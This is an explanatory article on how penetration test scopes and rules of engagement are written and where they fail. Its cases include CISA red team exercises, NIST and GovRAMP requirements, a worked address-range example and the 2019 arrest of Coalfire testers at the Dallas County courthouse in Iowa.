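# Penetration tests that went out of scope, and the rules of engagement meant to prevent it

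## What is a penetration test, and why does it need written limits?

A penetration test is an agreed attempt to break into an organisation's computer systems or buildings to find their weaknesses. Companies, hospitals and government departments order these tests to repair the weaknesses before a hostile intruder uses them. *CHECK penetration testing*, a page for public bodies by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), compares a test to a visit to the doctor to check blood pressure or cholesterol. But testers use the techniques of real intruders, often on systems in daily use, and can damage those systems. The organisation that orders the test, the client, therefore agrees with the testers beforehand on what they may do. The glossary entry *penetration testing*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as testing in which assessors try to defeat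 a system's security features while "typically working under specific constraints".

### One test from request to report

A test by CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, shows who does what. An organisation in a US critical infrastructure sector, one of those that provide essential services such as energy and water, asked CISA to attack it. *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (CISA, 2024), the advisory that CISA drafted with the organisation and released on 21 November, does not name the client. The two sides agreed on an outline, and the test then ran for about three months. Some of the client's people, whom CISA calls trusted agents, knew about the attack and dealt with the testers during it. The staff who defended the network evidently did not know, since they later declared a security incident.

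The testers started without any knowledge of the client's technology. They searched public sources for employees' names, worked out their email addresses and sent tailored fraudulent emails to 13 of them. One employee responded and ran two malicious files, but a security control that the testers had not discovered stopped both. The testers then looked for client machines exposed to the internet. On one web server they found an old service with a known flaw and a web shell, a small program through which anyone who finds it can run commands on the machine. The defenders did not know the web shell existed. The advisory's summary attributes it to a third party's earlier security assessment, but the detailed account says only that this is likely.

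The testers got in through the web shell. They reported it to the trusted agents at once, because a real attacker could have used it just as easily. From the web server they could read a shared drive with the personal folders of hundreds of users, where they collected 61 private keys and a file containing a working username and password. Within a week they had lasting access to four servers. About two weeks after entry they controlled a domain controller, the server that checks logins on a Windows network, which let them reach every Windows computer in the domain.

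Meanwhile, the testers' own report of the flaw had alerted the defenders, who spent several weeks cutting the testers off until only four machines still gave them access. The testers and the trusted agents then decided that the defenders should keep watching and reporting what they saw but stop blocking it. The testers reached several sensitive business systems but never found a way into the internal network that held the client's industrial control devices. One of the final findings was that management had given low priority to a vulnerability its own security team had already identified.

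Most tests are simpler than this. In the British government's testing scheme, NCSC's *Assured CHECK Scheme Buyer's Guide* describes a customer who contracts with a testing company, and a team leader who is responsible for the test and available to the customer throughout. MHCLG's *How to do penetration tests*, a checklist by the UK ministry for housing and local government, tells staff to give the testers working accounts, name a technical contact, note the internet addresses the testers will use, warn service providers in advance and list who may receive the report. Everyone concerned knows about the test, which the NIST manual *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008) calls overt testing. The manual notes that overt testing is cheaper, less risky and more common than covert testing. Covert testing gives a better picture of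 everyday security because the administrators are not on their guard.

### The people and the documents

A red team, such as CISA's, imitates a real attacker in pursuit of a goal, usually without telling the defenders. The trusted agents, also called the control team or white team, are the few people at the client who know about a secret test and can stop it. A third party is anyone affected by a test who did not agree to it, such as the company that hosts the client's servers, a business partner with a linked network, or a police officer who answers an alarm.

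Almost everything CISA's team did in those three months, from sending fraudulent emails to stealing keys, would have been a crime without the client's consent. That consent covers only what the person giving it has the right to permit, and that person does not always have the legal right that the contract assumes.

Testers and clients therefore put the consent in writing. The scope is the set of systems, places and people that the client has agreed to have tested, and everything else is out of scope. An exclusion list names items within the general scope that the testers must still leave alone. Scarfone and colleagues give the example of a payroll database that the client considers too important to risk.

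The rules of engagement set out when the testers may test what is in scope, which methods they may use, and whom they must contact. According to NIST's glossary entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, the rules also give the test team authority to carry out defined activities without further permission. Most organisations forbid their own staff to attack the company network, and the rules of engagement lift that ban for named people and a stated time.

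Testers carry a short, signed authorization letter to show that they have permission. Scarfone and colleagues suggest a memorandum of one or two pages that lists the permitted and prohibited activities and a contact whom a doubtful employee can call. A tester inside a building at night depends on this letter and on other people accepting it, as two testers learned when police arrested them in an Iowa courthouse in 2019.

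Lateral movement means using one compromised system to reach others connected to it. CISA's team did this when it went from the web server to the internal network and on to the domain controller. Deconfliction means finding out whether suspicious activity comes from the test or from a real attacker. In the same test, the defenders noticed someone misusing a key on a server that managed many other machines, and the trusted agents confirmed that it was the red team. If the intruder had been real, the client would have had to shut that server down, at considerable cost to its business.

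Testers and defenders need a way to tell a test apart from a real attack, called deconfliction, because good defenders may notice the test. When auditors from the US health department's inspector general's office (HHS OIG) simulated attacks on a small hospital, its staff flagged the activity as suspicious, which *A Small Southeastern Hospital Had Effective Cybersecurity Controls* reports as a strength.

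### Why the limits are hard to write

A client orders a penetration test to find ways into its network that it does not know about, so it cannot list them in advance as permitted or forbidden. Scarfone and colleagues divide a penetration test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Discovery and attack form a loop in which the testers break into one machine, use it to find connections that nobody could see from outside, and attack again. The client approves the limits during planning, before this loop begins.

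No one at the client could have written a rule about the web shell at that point, because the people in charge of the network had never heard of it. The trusted agents worked around this by assigning targets in stages. First they gave the testers address ranges containing sensitive systems. Once the testers controlled several servers there, the agents named their primary targets, including administrators' workstations. When the testers controlled those too, they asked what to target next, and the agents gave them four more ranges.

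Even a target that the client has expressly named can lead somewhere unforeseen. The administrators' workstations served several sensitive networks that the testers could not reach directly. The testers set up access on these machines, hoping that an employee would unknowingly carry the attack across by moving one to such a network. As far as they could tell, this never happened. But a list of addresses does not control where employees later take their workstations.

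Each limit also makes a test less like a real attack, which conflicts with the client's aim of finding out what a real attacker could do. Scarfone and colleagues note that tests are short and often narrow, and that organisations avoid techniques that might disrupt their systems, while attackers take whatever time they need and use whatever works. Excluding a payroll database protects it from the testers, but its owner learns less about how well it would withstand an attack.

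The conflict is sharpest at the edge of the client's own network. In a 2023 test of a US federal agency, CISA followed the agency's trusted connections to other organisations, obtained credentials at one partner and used them to access a machine at another. CISA notes that regular assessments rarely cover such paths because different organisations own the networks, legal agreements restrict testing, or vendors disclose too little, even though sophisticated attackers value these paths. CISA could follow them because it has legal power to look for weaknesses in federal systems with or without the agencies' authorization. A hired tester with authorization from only one client has no such power over that client's partners.

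Removing the limits wouldn't solve the problem either, because the attacks are real. Scarfone and colleagues warn that a penetration test can damage systems or make them unusable, and that even experienced testers can reduce this risk but never remove it. Clients therefore accept some loss of realism, and sometimes they choose a less realistic test because they can learn more from it.

Two CISA tests from 2026 show this second kind of trade. Both clients had asked to be tested, according to ExecutiveGov, a trade publication. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) identifies one of them as a water utility. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) reports that three of the utility's employees clicked on malicious links, and that its defenders isolated the affected computers after about 10,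 two and 20 minutes, which cut the testers off. The utility's own IT staff then ran the testers' program on a chosen machine so that the test could continue as if an intruder had got in. The testers eventually took full control of the Windows domain through an account with excessive permissions. A strictly realistic test might have stopped at the isolated computers, and the utility would not have learned about that account.

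Since no one can write down the paths in advance, the documents limit where testers may go, what they may do and when they must stop. Scarfone and colleagues mention tests that end when the testers reach a certain level of access, or when their next step would cause damage. They also advise stating prohibited activities in the plan "in a way that leaves no room for interpretation", and having the testers meet the client's contact if questions about scope come up during the test. The second piece of advice implies that clients cannot fully follow the first, because something will come up that the plan does not cover. The safety of the test then depends on a tester noticing the gap and being able to reach the contact.

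### Six failure patterns

Tests that break their limits, or that lose the protection of their permission, go wrong in six ways:

- *Invalid permission*: the person who agreed to the test had no right to permit it, or no right to permit all of it.
- *Unclear text*: the client and the testers read the same document differently.
- *Wrong target*: the testers attack a system, building or person that the client never put in scope.
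- *Connected system*: the testers begin in scope and pass through a connection into a system whose owner did not agree.
- *Forbidden action*: the target is in scope, but the testers do something to it that the rules prohibit.
- *Test mistaken for an attack*: defenders, police or bystanders take a permitted test for a real attack and respond as they would to one.

Some failures, such as invalid permission and unclear text, are in the paperwork before testing starts. Others happen during the test, when testers attack the wrong target, affect a connected system or take a forbidden action. Careful drafting makes these rarer but cannot rule them out. Someone may also mistake a test for an attack even when the testers have followed every rule. One failure can lead to another. For example, if the rules are ambiguous about which buildings are in scope, a tester may enter the wrong one, and the people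 there may call the police.

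## What do the scope and rules-of-engagement documents contain?

A commercial penetration test usually involves four documents: a master agreement, a service order, the rules of engagement and an authorization letter. Lawyers and purchasing staff tend to write the agreement and the order. Technical staff write the rules, and the testers carry the letter to show anyone who stops them on site. Because different people describe the same permission, often weeks apart, the documents can contradict one another.

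### The four papers and their order

The master agreement is the lasting contract between a client and a testing company. They negotiate it once, and it sets the terms for payment, insurance, confidentiality, and who pays if a test breaks something on every job they do together. It rarely names a computer or a building. NIST's 2008 manual by Scarfone and colleagues recommends that organisations always involve legal advisers in intrusive tests. The advisers may add clauses that limit liability, or have outside testers sign a nondisclosure agreement. It also says outside testers should take on some of the risk, which can mean paying for damage.

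The service order, which many firms call a statement of work, covers one test. It states the kind of test, the sites or systems in broad terms, the dates, the price and the report the client will receive. The rules of engagement add the detail testers need during the work, down to individual machines and techniques. The authorization letter summarizes these documents for people who haven't seen them and must decide on the spot whether the testers have permission.

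Some firms use fewer documents or divide the contents differently. *Sample Rules of Engagement*, a template for scanning a government agency's systems, also serves as the authorization to proceed. The testing firm RMA Security's *Rules of Engagement* template has fields for the scope, but the firm notes on it that the statement of work formalizes the actual terms. A tester who moves between clients therefore can't assume that a document titled "rules of engagement" grants permission. NIST uses the name "assessment plan" for a document that contains everything in the rules of engagement except permission to do things that the organisation normally forbids.

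Many master agreements have an order-of-precedence clause that ranks the documents in case they conflict. A common ranking puts the master agreement first, then the service order, then attachments such as the rules of engagement. The parties can reverse the ranking for one subject, for instance by agreeing that the rules of engagement prevail on testing methods. Without such a clause, a court will generally try to read the documents together and tends to give a specific term more weight than a general one.

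Testers work from the rules of engagement, which usually rank below the service order. If the order allows testing "during business hours" and the rules allow it until midnight, a tester who follows the rules at ten in the evening may be breaching the order. The authorization letter ranks lower still, since it normally only reports permission that the other documents grant, but it may be the only one of the four that a police officer sees. In 2019, Iowa's court officials and the testing company Coalfire interpreted such a set of documents differently.

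### NIST's lists of 2003 and 2008

US federal guidance has had a list of required contents for more than twenty years. Wack, Tracy and Souppaya (2003), in *Guideline on Network Security Testing*, wrote for federal agencies, though other organisations could follow the advice voluntarily. The authors insist on formal permission before a test starts. They note that people often call this permission the rules of engagement, and they want it to include nine things:

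- the addresses or address ranges to test
- any machines or parts of the network that the testers must leave alone
- the acceptable techniques and tools
- the times of day for testing
- a fixed period after which the test is over
- the addresses from which the testers will attack
- contacts for the testing team, the target systems and the networks
- measures to keep false alarms from reaching the police
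- the handling of the information that the testers collect

The guideline's item about the police is one line long and does not name the measures. Two other parts of the guideline could help. If administrators have the testers' addresses, they can recognise the test in their own records. For secret tests, the guideline describes a go-between, much like CISA's trusted agents, who makes sure that the organisation verifies an attack before responding. Both measures help only when the person who notices something works for the client, since a neighbour who sees a torch moving behind a window at night has neither the address list nor the go-between's number.

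NIST replaced the guideline in 2008 with the manual by Scarfone and colleagues, which deals with the police in more places. The plan should record any requirement to inform the police and name the person who will do it. For a secret test, it should also set out how staff pass on reports of suspicious activity, so that they don't report the test to outsiders as a breach. Where physical security is in scope, the testers should have a form with signatures and contact details to show to police or guards. This form is separate from the one- or two-page memorandum described earlier, which is meant for the client's own users and system owners. A team with only the memorandum may have nothing suitable to show the police. Each client still decides whether to warn the local police beforehand.

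The 2008 manual also contains a seven-part template for rules of engagement. The introduction states the purpose, boundaries, assumptions and risks. The logistics part names everyone involved and gives the schedule, site and equipment. The communication part covers routine contact and incident handling, including criteria for halting the test and a process for resuming it. The next three parts cover the target systems and exclusion list, the permitted and prohibited activities and how data will be handled, and the reports due. On the last page, at least the test team leader and the client's senior management sign that they understand the scope and boundaries. The manual presents this structure as illustrative and lets organisations arrange it as they like.

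Most of what NIST added between 2003 and 2008 concerns what can go wrong in a test. The nine items from 2003 include no rule for stopping, no way to change the permission once the test is running, and no mention of systems that belong to somebody else. The 2008 manual addresses all three.

### What a current requirement adds

NIST's manuals are guidance, but companies that sell cloud services to American governments must meet requirements. GovRAMP's *Penetration Testing Requirements Guide* (2026) applies to services that state and local governments buy through the GovRAMP programme, formerly StateRAMP. The older guidance on penetration tests from FedRAMP, the federal programme, has much the same wording. In both programmes, an independent assessor tests the service and writes the rules of engagement from information the cloud company supplies.

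Both programmes tell the assessor to follow the 2008 manual. GovRAMP's guide cites the manual's Appendix C in one place and Appendix B in another. The rules-of-engagement template is in Appendix B, while Appendix C covers testing application software. Readers who know the manual will find the right page, but the error shows how easily a document can contradict itself when it states the same rule twice.

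The biggest difference from NIST's advice is that GovRAMP does not let the cloud company narrow the scope freely. It prescribes six attack paths, including trying to get from one customer's account into another's and trying to trick the company's staff by email. An assessor who omits a path must explain why, and may report the omission as a high-risk finding. A narrow test could mislead the government that uses the report to decide whether to trust the service, since it may not know what was left out, as the client in an ordinary test would.

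The programmes also differ from NIST on where to test. NIST suggests that organisations consider testing a copy of the system when using techniques likely to make the original unavailable. GovRAMP warns that such copies often differ from the live system, which it expects to be robust enough to withstand the test. It also asks the company to create a temporary customer account if no suitable one exists, so that testers can attack across accounts without targeting a real customer.

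FedRAMP's guidance is stricter on procedure. A government official must approve the rules before testing, the schedule must give a start and end date and time for each test period, and every subsystem needs a technical contact with a backup. FedRAMP has since begun to move its requirements into a single set of rules. These took effect on 4 July 2026 for services that apply by a newer route called 20x, according to a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Most others have until 1 January 2027. FedRAMP will stop taking new applications by the older route on 11 June 2027, according to its *Propelling Change* (2026). Rules of engagement seem likely to survive the change, because the consultancy Elevate Consult reads the new rules as calling for red team exercises under defined rules of engagement at the higher levels of assurance.

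| Field | Wack and colleagues, 2003 | NIST, 2008 | GovRAMP, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Addresses or ranges | Number of systems and their addresses | Addresses, web addresses, devices, software, hardware |
| Exclusions | Machines or parts of the network | Address, preferably also name | A reason for each omitted attack path |
| Systems of other owners | No item | Usually the owner's written consent | Documented permission, which the cloud company obtains |
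| Methods | Acceptable techniques and tools | Permitted and prohibited activities in detail | Methods for each target, plus cover stories agreed before signing |
| Police | Measures against false alarms | Any duty to inform them; a signed form for physical tests | Through NIST's template |
| Stopping | No item | Criteria for halting, process for resuming | Chain of communication and procedures for incidents |

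### One scope, worked through

The list of targets looks like the easiest field to fill in, since it consists mostly of numbers. Take a fictional client, Marsh Lane Clinics, which runs a handful of outpatient clinics and has ordered a test from the internet. Its addresses come from blocks that internet standards reserve for examples, so no real machine should answer to them. The scope has four lines:

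- In scope: `203.0.113.0/24`
- In scope: `*.marshlane.example`
- Excluded: `203.0.113.64/27` (telephone system)
- Excluded: `203.0.113.10` (payroll server)

An address of this kind consists of 32 binary digits, and the number after the slash tells how many of them are fixed. With 24 fixed, eight are free, which gives 2⁸ = 256 addresses, ending in 0 to 255. The excluded block has 27 fixed digits and five free ones, so it holds 2⁵ = 32 addresses, ending in 64 to 95. The payroll server lies outside that block and takes away one more:

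256 − 32 − 1 = 223

Had the payroll server been at 203.0.113.70, the two exclusions would have overlapped and 224 addresses would have remained.

The testers now have 223 permitted addresses, but they don't know how many machines that is. Some addresses are probably unused, and one machine can have several. If the payroll server has a second network connection at 203.0.113.140, the exclusion covers only one of its two addresses, and a tester can test only permitted addresses and still hit the machine the clinic wanted to protect. This is a good reason to follow NIST's advice to list excluded systems by name as well as by address.

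A typing error in an IP address, such as "131" for "113", can also send the whole test to a stranger's network. NIST therefore tells testers who receive a list of addresses to verify before they start that the public ones belong to the client, for example by checking public registers of address owners.

The line with the asterisk covers names. On the internet a name such as www.marshlane.example leads to an address, and whoever controls the domain decides which one. The asterisk stands for any name in front of the dot, so the clinic doesn't have to remember every website it has ever set up. Three names turn up when the testers start looking:

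| Name | Leads to | By the domain line | By the address lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| www.marshlane.example | 203.0.113.20 | In scope | In scope |
| payroll.marshlane.example | 203.0.113.10 | In scope | Excluded |
| booking.marshlane.example | 198.51.100.25 | In scope | Not listed |

The website case is clear. Most testers would treat the payroll server as off limits, and they would be right, although none of the four lines includes a rule that exclusions take precedence.

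The booking page is a harder case because its address belongs to an outside supplier that runs appointment software for Marsh Lane and many other clinics. The testers may attack it if a target has to match only one of the two "in scope" lines, but not if it has to match both, and nobody can tell from the four lines which the clinic meant. The clinic surely cares about the page, because patients type personal details into it. But the supplier has signed nothing, and an attack that crashed its server would stop other clinics from booking appointments too. The testers could try to examine only the clinic's own settings and leave the server alone, but from outside they often can't separate the two, since every request to the page runs on the supplier's machine.

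The guidance is against testing the supplier's server in this case. NIST expects the other network's owner to consent in writing, and GovRAMP and FedRAMP rule out testing anything without explicitly documented permission. But the testers still have to notice that the server may be off limits. Testers commonly work through a wildcard by having a program look up every name under the domain and pass the addresses to a scanner, a tool that probes machines for open services and known flaws. Unless someone first compares each address with the permitted range, the supplier's server will be scanned with everything else.

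The names a wildcard covers can also change. If the clinic's marketing staff set up a new name next Tuesday, the wildcard covers it, though nobody decided that it should. People may also disagree about what the asterisk means. On the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, an asterisk covers one level of names, so it would match booking.marshlane.example but not test.booking.marshlane.example. A tester who follows that rule would arrive at a different list from one who takes the asterisk to mean "everything". Wildcards are not unusual in these documents. RMA Security's template has a field for address ranges and a field for domains, and its sample entry for domains is a wildcard.

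Three more sentences would repair most of Marsh Lane's scope:

- A machine is in scope only if its address lies in the listed range.
- Exclusions override every other line.
- If a name leads to an address outside the range, the testers leave it alone and tell the client's contact.

The repair has a price, because the booking page now stays untested until the supplier agrees, and a real attacker wouldn't wait for that.

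The scope of a wireless test needs to describe places as well as addresses, because testers probing networks from inside a clinic also pick up networks from the office next door. NIST advises testers to physically locate a device before probing it, and to be careful even with unknown devices that seem to be inside the building, since these may belong to a visitor.

### Methods, hours, contacts and data

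NIST also wants the plan to describe the testing methods, including the type of testing, the approach and the tools. If the testers will crack passwords, for example, the plan should state whether they will intercept the passwords on the network or copy them from a machine. The choice matters to the client because intercepting network traffic may also capture employees' private data or data that belongs to other organisations.

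A rule about testing methods is easier to check if it sets a number than if it only says something like "avoid disruption". Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing*, which the testing firm publishes for its clients, limits password spraying to one attempt per account per hour. Password spraying means trying one common password on many accounts, then another. Many systems lock an account after several wrong guesses, so a faster pace could shut employees out of their work. The limit allows at most 24 guesses per account per day, which both the tester and the client can count in the logs.

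For social engineering tests, GovRAMP asks the cloud company and the assessor to agree on the pretext, the story the testers will tell, before anyone signs the rules. The testers might, for example, claim to be calling from the help desk. In the email test, the cloud company has to let the messages through its filters, because the aim is to see how employees respond. The assessor must destroy any passwords that employees give away, and reports the employees' roles but not their names.

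Some actions are neither clearly permitted nor clearly banned. Marsh Lane might permit password guessing and ban denial of service, which means making a system unavailable. During the test, someone finds a flaw that would give access to a server, but using it might restart the server, perhaps one time in fifty. It would be unclear whether using the flaw was a permitted break-in or a banned outage. The rules need a default for such cases, and the safe default is for testers to ask first.

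The rules of engagement set testing hours to protect the client's business. NIST's template suggests evenings for a site in daily operation. But fewer people are around at night to repair what breaks, so the best hours are often those when few customers and at least one administrator are present. The rules should name a time zone if the testers and the client are in different ones. They also set an end date. NIST says the client should disable the testers' accounts when the test is over, and the testers should remove their tools from the client's machines.

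The contact list matters most when something has already gone wrong. NIST asks for a primary and an alternate contact on both sides, and GovRAMP's template lists contacts including the system owner, the trusted agent and escalation contacts. In a secret test, the contact has to be someone who knows about it, which is why European rules for tests of banks require a control team. The testers' source IP addresses belong with the contacts, because a defender who sees an attack from a listed address knows whom to call. NIST allows the client to set its alarms to ignore those addresses if that suits the goals of the test.

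The data rules cover the information testers collect. A finished test report shows how to break into the client, and the testers' laptops hold the raw findings. NIST calls for encryption and tells testers not to leave laptops in unlocked cars. The testers wipe the data at the end of the test. Some clients bar outside testers from having the data after the final report, in which case one of the client's own staff should check that it was wiped. GovRAMP calls for sensitive material in the report to be masked so that no reader can recover it. Marsh Lane would want a stricter rule because its data are patients' records, under which a tester who reaches the database notes the number of records without copying any.

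The testers' log helps them answer accusations and lets the client tell their traces from a real intruder's. NIST says a manual log should record at least the date and time, the tester's name, the source and target machines, the tool, the command and any comments. If a clinic's server fails at 21:40, the log shows whether a tester was working on it at the time.

### Stopping, and changing the scope

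NIST's template calls for criteria for halting a test, and the manual describes two situations they should cover, damage caused by the testers and signs of a real intruder. NIST recommends that testing stop until the organisation has dealt with the incident and approved a restart, although in many cases testing needs to pause only on the systems involved.

If the plan requires testers to stop when an incident occurs, it has to define an incident and name the person who can restart the test. Depending on the definition, a tester who finds a web shell, as happened in CISA's test, would either stop or report it and carry on.

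According to NIST, testers should follow the plan unless the person who originally signed it or the person in command gives them specific permission to deviate, normally in writing. A contact who can answer questions about the scope therefore may not have the authority to change it. NIST also recommends that testers keep a signed copy of the plan that includes every update, and reread it during the test.

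Suppose the Marsh Lane testers reach the booking page at ten in the evening and phone the contact on duty, a network administrator. She can tell them that the address belongs to a supplier, but she can't add it to the scope because she didn't sign the rules. The clinic's chief information officer, who did sign them, could add a line the next morning, but he can't consent on the supplier's behalf. The supplier would have to agree in writing, and if it rents its server, the hosting company may have to agree too. In a two-week test, this can take longer than the time left, and the testers would then list the booking page in their report as found but not tested. Removing a target from the scope is much quicker. The administrator can do that over the phone, as long as the rules let her, because it doesn't require the supplier's consent.

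## What went wrong at the Dallas County courthouse in 2019?

Shortly after midnight one night in September 2019, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn entered the Dallas County courthouse in Adel, Iowa, to carry out a penetration test for the state's court system. They worked for Coalfire, a security company based in Colorado, and carried a signed authorization letter. The sheriff sent them to jail anyway, because the building belonged to the county and nobody there had agreed to the test.

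The client was the Iowa Judicial Branch, acting through its head office, State Court Administration. Iowa's courts are a state institution, but counties own and protect the courthouses where the courts sit (Associated Press, 2019).

### The 2015 papers and their second use

The Judicial Branch first hired Coalfire in 2015. The two sides signed a master agreement, a service order and rules of engagement, and Coalfire delivered its report that May. These dates come from *Plaintiffs’ Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment*, which lawyers for DeMercurio and Wynn filed in their later lawsuit against the county and its sheriff.

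Coalfire drafted a new contract for the 2019 test from the 2015 papers, and no lawyer for the courts reviewed it. Court officials told senators this on 4 October 2019, according to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's nonpartisan summary, *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019). They described the 2015 test as mild, with the testers working in business hours, keeping to areas that the courts control and breaking into nothing. To the officials, a normal test meant plugging a harmless imitation of a malicious device into a computer, sitting down at an empty desk to see whether anyone objected, or following an employee through a staff door.

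The officials added that in 2015 someone had told Coalfire that the courts do not control the courthouses, and they conceded that perhaps nobody repeated this in 2019. By their account, Coalfire copied the wording but lost part of what both sides had taken it to mean. DeMercurio and Wynn had never worked for this client, so they relied on the text and on what the officials told them by phone.

The new contract, worth $75,000, covered the courts' buildings as well as their computer systems. The state released the papers on 18 September, and the Associated Press (2019) reported that they named three buildings for physical testing: the Judicial Branch Building and the Polk County Courthouse, both in Des Moines, and the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel. The testers said in their court filing that the client wanted tests at three of five listed sites, but in a 2026 statement they said five sites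 were authorized. All of these accounts include the Dallas County Courthouse.

KrebsOnSecurity (2020), which interviewed both testers, reported that they were allowed to impersonate staff and contractors, invent pretexts, follow employees through doors and enter restricted areas. Security Today's *Men Arrested For Breaking Into Iowa Courthouse Were Hired to Conduct Security* reported that they could also search rubbish and pick locks. They were not allowed to force doors open, subvert alarm systems or enter areas that require protective equipment. The contract excluded parts of the Judicial Branch Building but listed no exclusions for the county courthouses, so a tester could easily conclude that the whole courthouse was in scope.

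One section of the rules of engagement allowed testing between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. Mountain time, although Iowa is on Central time, an hour ahead. Another section allowed physical testing "during the day and evening".

Coalfire also asked whether to inform the local police in advance. Mark Headlee, the courts' director of information technology, marked "no".

The separate authorization letter, titled "Social Engineering Authorization", listed the names and mobile numbers of the three court employees who had signed it: Headlee, his colleague John Hoover, and Andrew Shirley. No county official signed it.

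### The night of 11 September

The testers had been in Des Moines for several days before they drove to Adel. In Dark Reading's *Pen Testers Who Got Arrested Doing Their Jobs Tell All* (2020), they recalled getting into three other buildings after hours, where the alarms did not alert the police. At the Polk County Courthouse, they had connected a small device to the network for remote access. They had also left a business card in the Judicial Branch Building, and on the morning of 10 September a court employee emailed to congratulate them on getting in.

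The testers' court filing has the fullest timeline of the following night. It was written to persuade a judge that the case should go on, and its account of the sheriff's motives is argument. But most of its times come from police body and dashboard cameras, and several of its main points rest on what the sheriff and his sergeant conceded under oath, so those parts deserve more trust.

DeMercurio and Wynn started at the front entrance, where someone had locked the door without latching it, so it opened. They pulled it shut to test the lock, and DeMercurio slid a notched plastic cutting board into the gap and released the latch. The alarm sounded within about half a minute, and they kept inspecting the building while they waited to see whether anyone would come.

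Officer Terry Wright of the Adel police reached the north doors at about 12:31 a.m., and Deputy Aaron Sanchez of the sheriff's office reached the south doors at 12:38. The officers had trouble with their access cards and could not get in. At 12:40:55 the testers came down the stairs with their hands raised, and within about a minute they had given Sanchez their driving licences and the letter.

Sergeant Vanderleest took the letter and phoned Shirley. Meanwhile, Wynn offered to show the deputies the service order and rules of engagement, which he said were on the laptop in his backpack. Vanderleest acknowledged the offer but did not accept it. By 12:47, five deputies and Wright were standing with the testers. At 12:53, Vanderleest told his colleagues that the courts' security chief had confirmed the contract and that the men were "good to go". Sanchez passed this on to the testers at 12:54,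 a little over 13 minutes after they had come down the stairs. The testers stayed to answer more questions.

Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived at 12:56, having just told Vanderleest by phone that the courthouse belonged to the county, not the court. Deputy Marchant said he had better turn off his camera, and did. At 12:57 Leonard asked the testers whether they realised whose building it was. DeMercurio answered that this was the address the client had given them. Less than 45 seconds later, Leonard asked Wright to take them into custody. Wright objected that it was a county matter and soon left. Leonard told his deputies that the two were going to jail, and started to name trespass as the charge but broke off. At 1:04 the deputies handcuffed them for burglary.

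Leonard admitted in his deposition that he had not spoken to any state employee before he ordered the arrest, that he was angry, and that he took the break-in personally. He phoned Shirley from the jail at 1:46 a.m. Shirley insisted that the men were doing their job, pointed out that the courts had offices in the building, and told Leonard he would regret the arrest.

Accounts differ on what the people named in the letter told the police. KrebsOnSecurity quotes Dan Goodin of Ars Technica, who had interviewed Leonard, as saying that one listed contact did not answer the deputies' calls and another did not believe the men had permission for physical intrusions. The testers mention only the call to Shirley. These accounts can both be true, since the letter named three people, though it is unclear when the doubting contact spoke. The call to Shirley is better supported. Vanderleest described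 it on camera, and Leonard wrote in an email, reported by Security Today, that an employee had told his sergeant to let the men go. But Shirley's written statement to the sheriff's investigators was more cautious than "good to go" suggests. He recalled telling the sergeant that he *thought* the letter covered the situation.

Leonard later gave a different reason for the arrest, testifying that he had not believed Shirley because Shirley would not come to the jail. Shirley denies that anyone asked him to come. The cameras recorded Leonard objecting only that the state had no authority over the building, and Vanderleest agreed under oath that this was the sheriff's only argument that night.

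The sheriff also told Ars Technica that the men had crouched behind a balcony and that their backpacks had reminded him and his deputies of pressure-cooker bombs. He was not there when the men came down the stairs, and no officer asked to look inside the backpacks before the arrest. The testers recalled in Dark Reading that they called out their names and their employer's business from the top of the staircase, heard nothing back, and went down slowly with their hands visible.

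### Jail, charges and a settlement

The testers spent about 20 hours in custody. At around nine that morning they appeared before a magistrate in the same courthouse, and she raised their bail from $5,000 to $50,000 each. Leonard testified that a district court administrator had convinced him before 8 a.m. that the people on the letter really were state employees. He also said that he and the county attorney, Chuck Sinnard, had warned the magistrate that the men might be telling the truth. Sinnard contradicted him under oath, saying that he had gone to the hearing to request bail and that Leonard had given him nothing new to pass on. The magistrate said in an affidavit that she would have considered releasing the men without bail if she had known who had hired them.

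Coalfire paid the two men's bail. According to DeMercurio, the company's legal team had argued that the men should sort it out themselves because the county was not charging Coalfire, but the chief executive, Tom McAndrew, overruled the team. While the men were still in jail, their boss told them by phone that the client had disavowed them.

The sheriff's complaint accused them of third-degree burglary, a felony that carries up to five years in prison, and of possessing burglary tools. In late October 2019 Sinnard reduced the charges to trespass, a misdemeanour. According to TechSpot's *Iowa hired a cybersecurity firm to do penetration testing*, McAndrew called the situation "completely ridiculous". Sinnard dropped the charges on 30 January 2020, saying in a joint statement with Coalfire that further prosecution would not best serve justice or the protection of the public. McAndrew told KrebsOnSecurity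 that the arrests would stay in a federal database and that he knew of no legal way to remove them.

DeMercurio and Wynn then sued Dallas County and Leonard, and settled for $600,000 on 21 January 2026. Their lawyer announced the settlement in Diaz (2026), *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*, and noted that the men could not hold the Judicial Branch liable in court because the legislature has given it immunity. According to Reason's *Brickbat* (2026), the county had "wrongly arrested" the men. They said in De Mercurio and Wynn (2026), *De Mercurio and Wynn’s Joint Statement on Settlement with Dallas County*, that the settlement confirmed their work was authorized.

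The county paid in exchange for a release of claims and dismissal of the lawsuit, and Diaz mentioned no admission of fault. The payment suggests that the county did not want to defend the arrest before a jury. Neither the criminal case nor the lawsuit ended in a verdict, so it remains unsettled whether the courts had the authority to let anyone into the building at midnight.

### Who could give permission?

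Leonard argued that the courthouse belonged to the taxpayers of Dallas County and that the state could not authorize a break-in there. County officials considered the letter invalid for the same reason. Senator Amy Sinclair, who chaired the Senate hearing, agreed because the Judicial Branch neither owned the building nor provided its security.

The testers argued in their lawsuit that the courts and the county shared control of the courthouse. The county must provide the courts with space, and Leonard conceded that the courts were a "rent-free tenant". A judge chaired the committee that handled the building's security. In 2008 a judge issued a security order for the whole courthouse, and in 2017 the Iowa Supreme Court banned weapons from courtrooms and the public areas of every courthouse in the state. Under joint guidelines that court and county officials developed in 2015 (Iowa State Association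 of Counties, *Guidelines for Court Public Bldg Security*, 2016), each county's security committee is to send its minutes to both the county supervisors and the district's chief judge.

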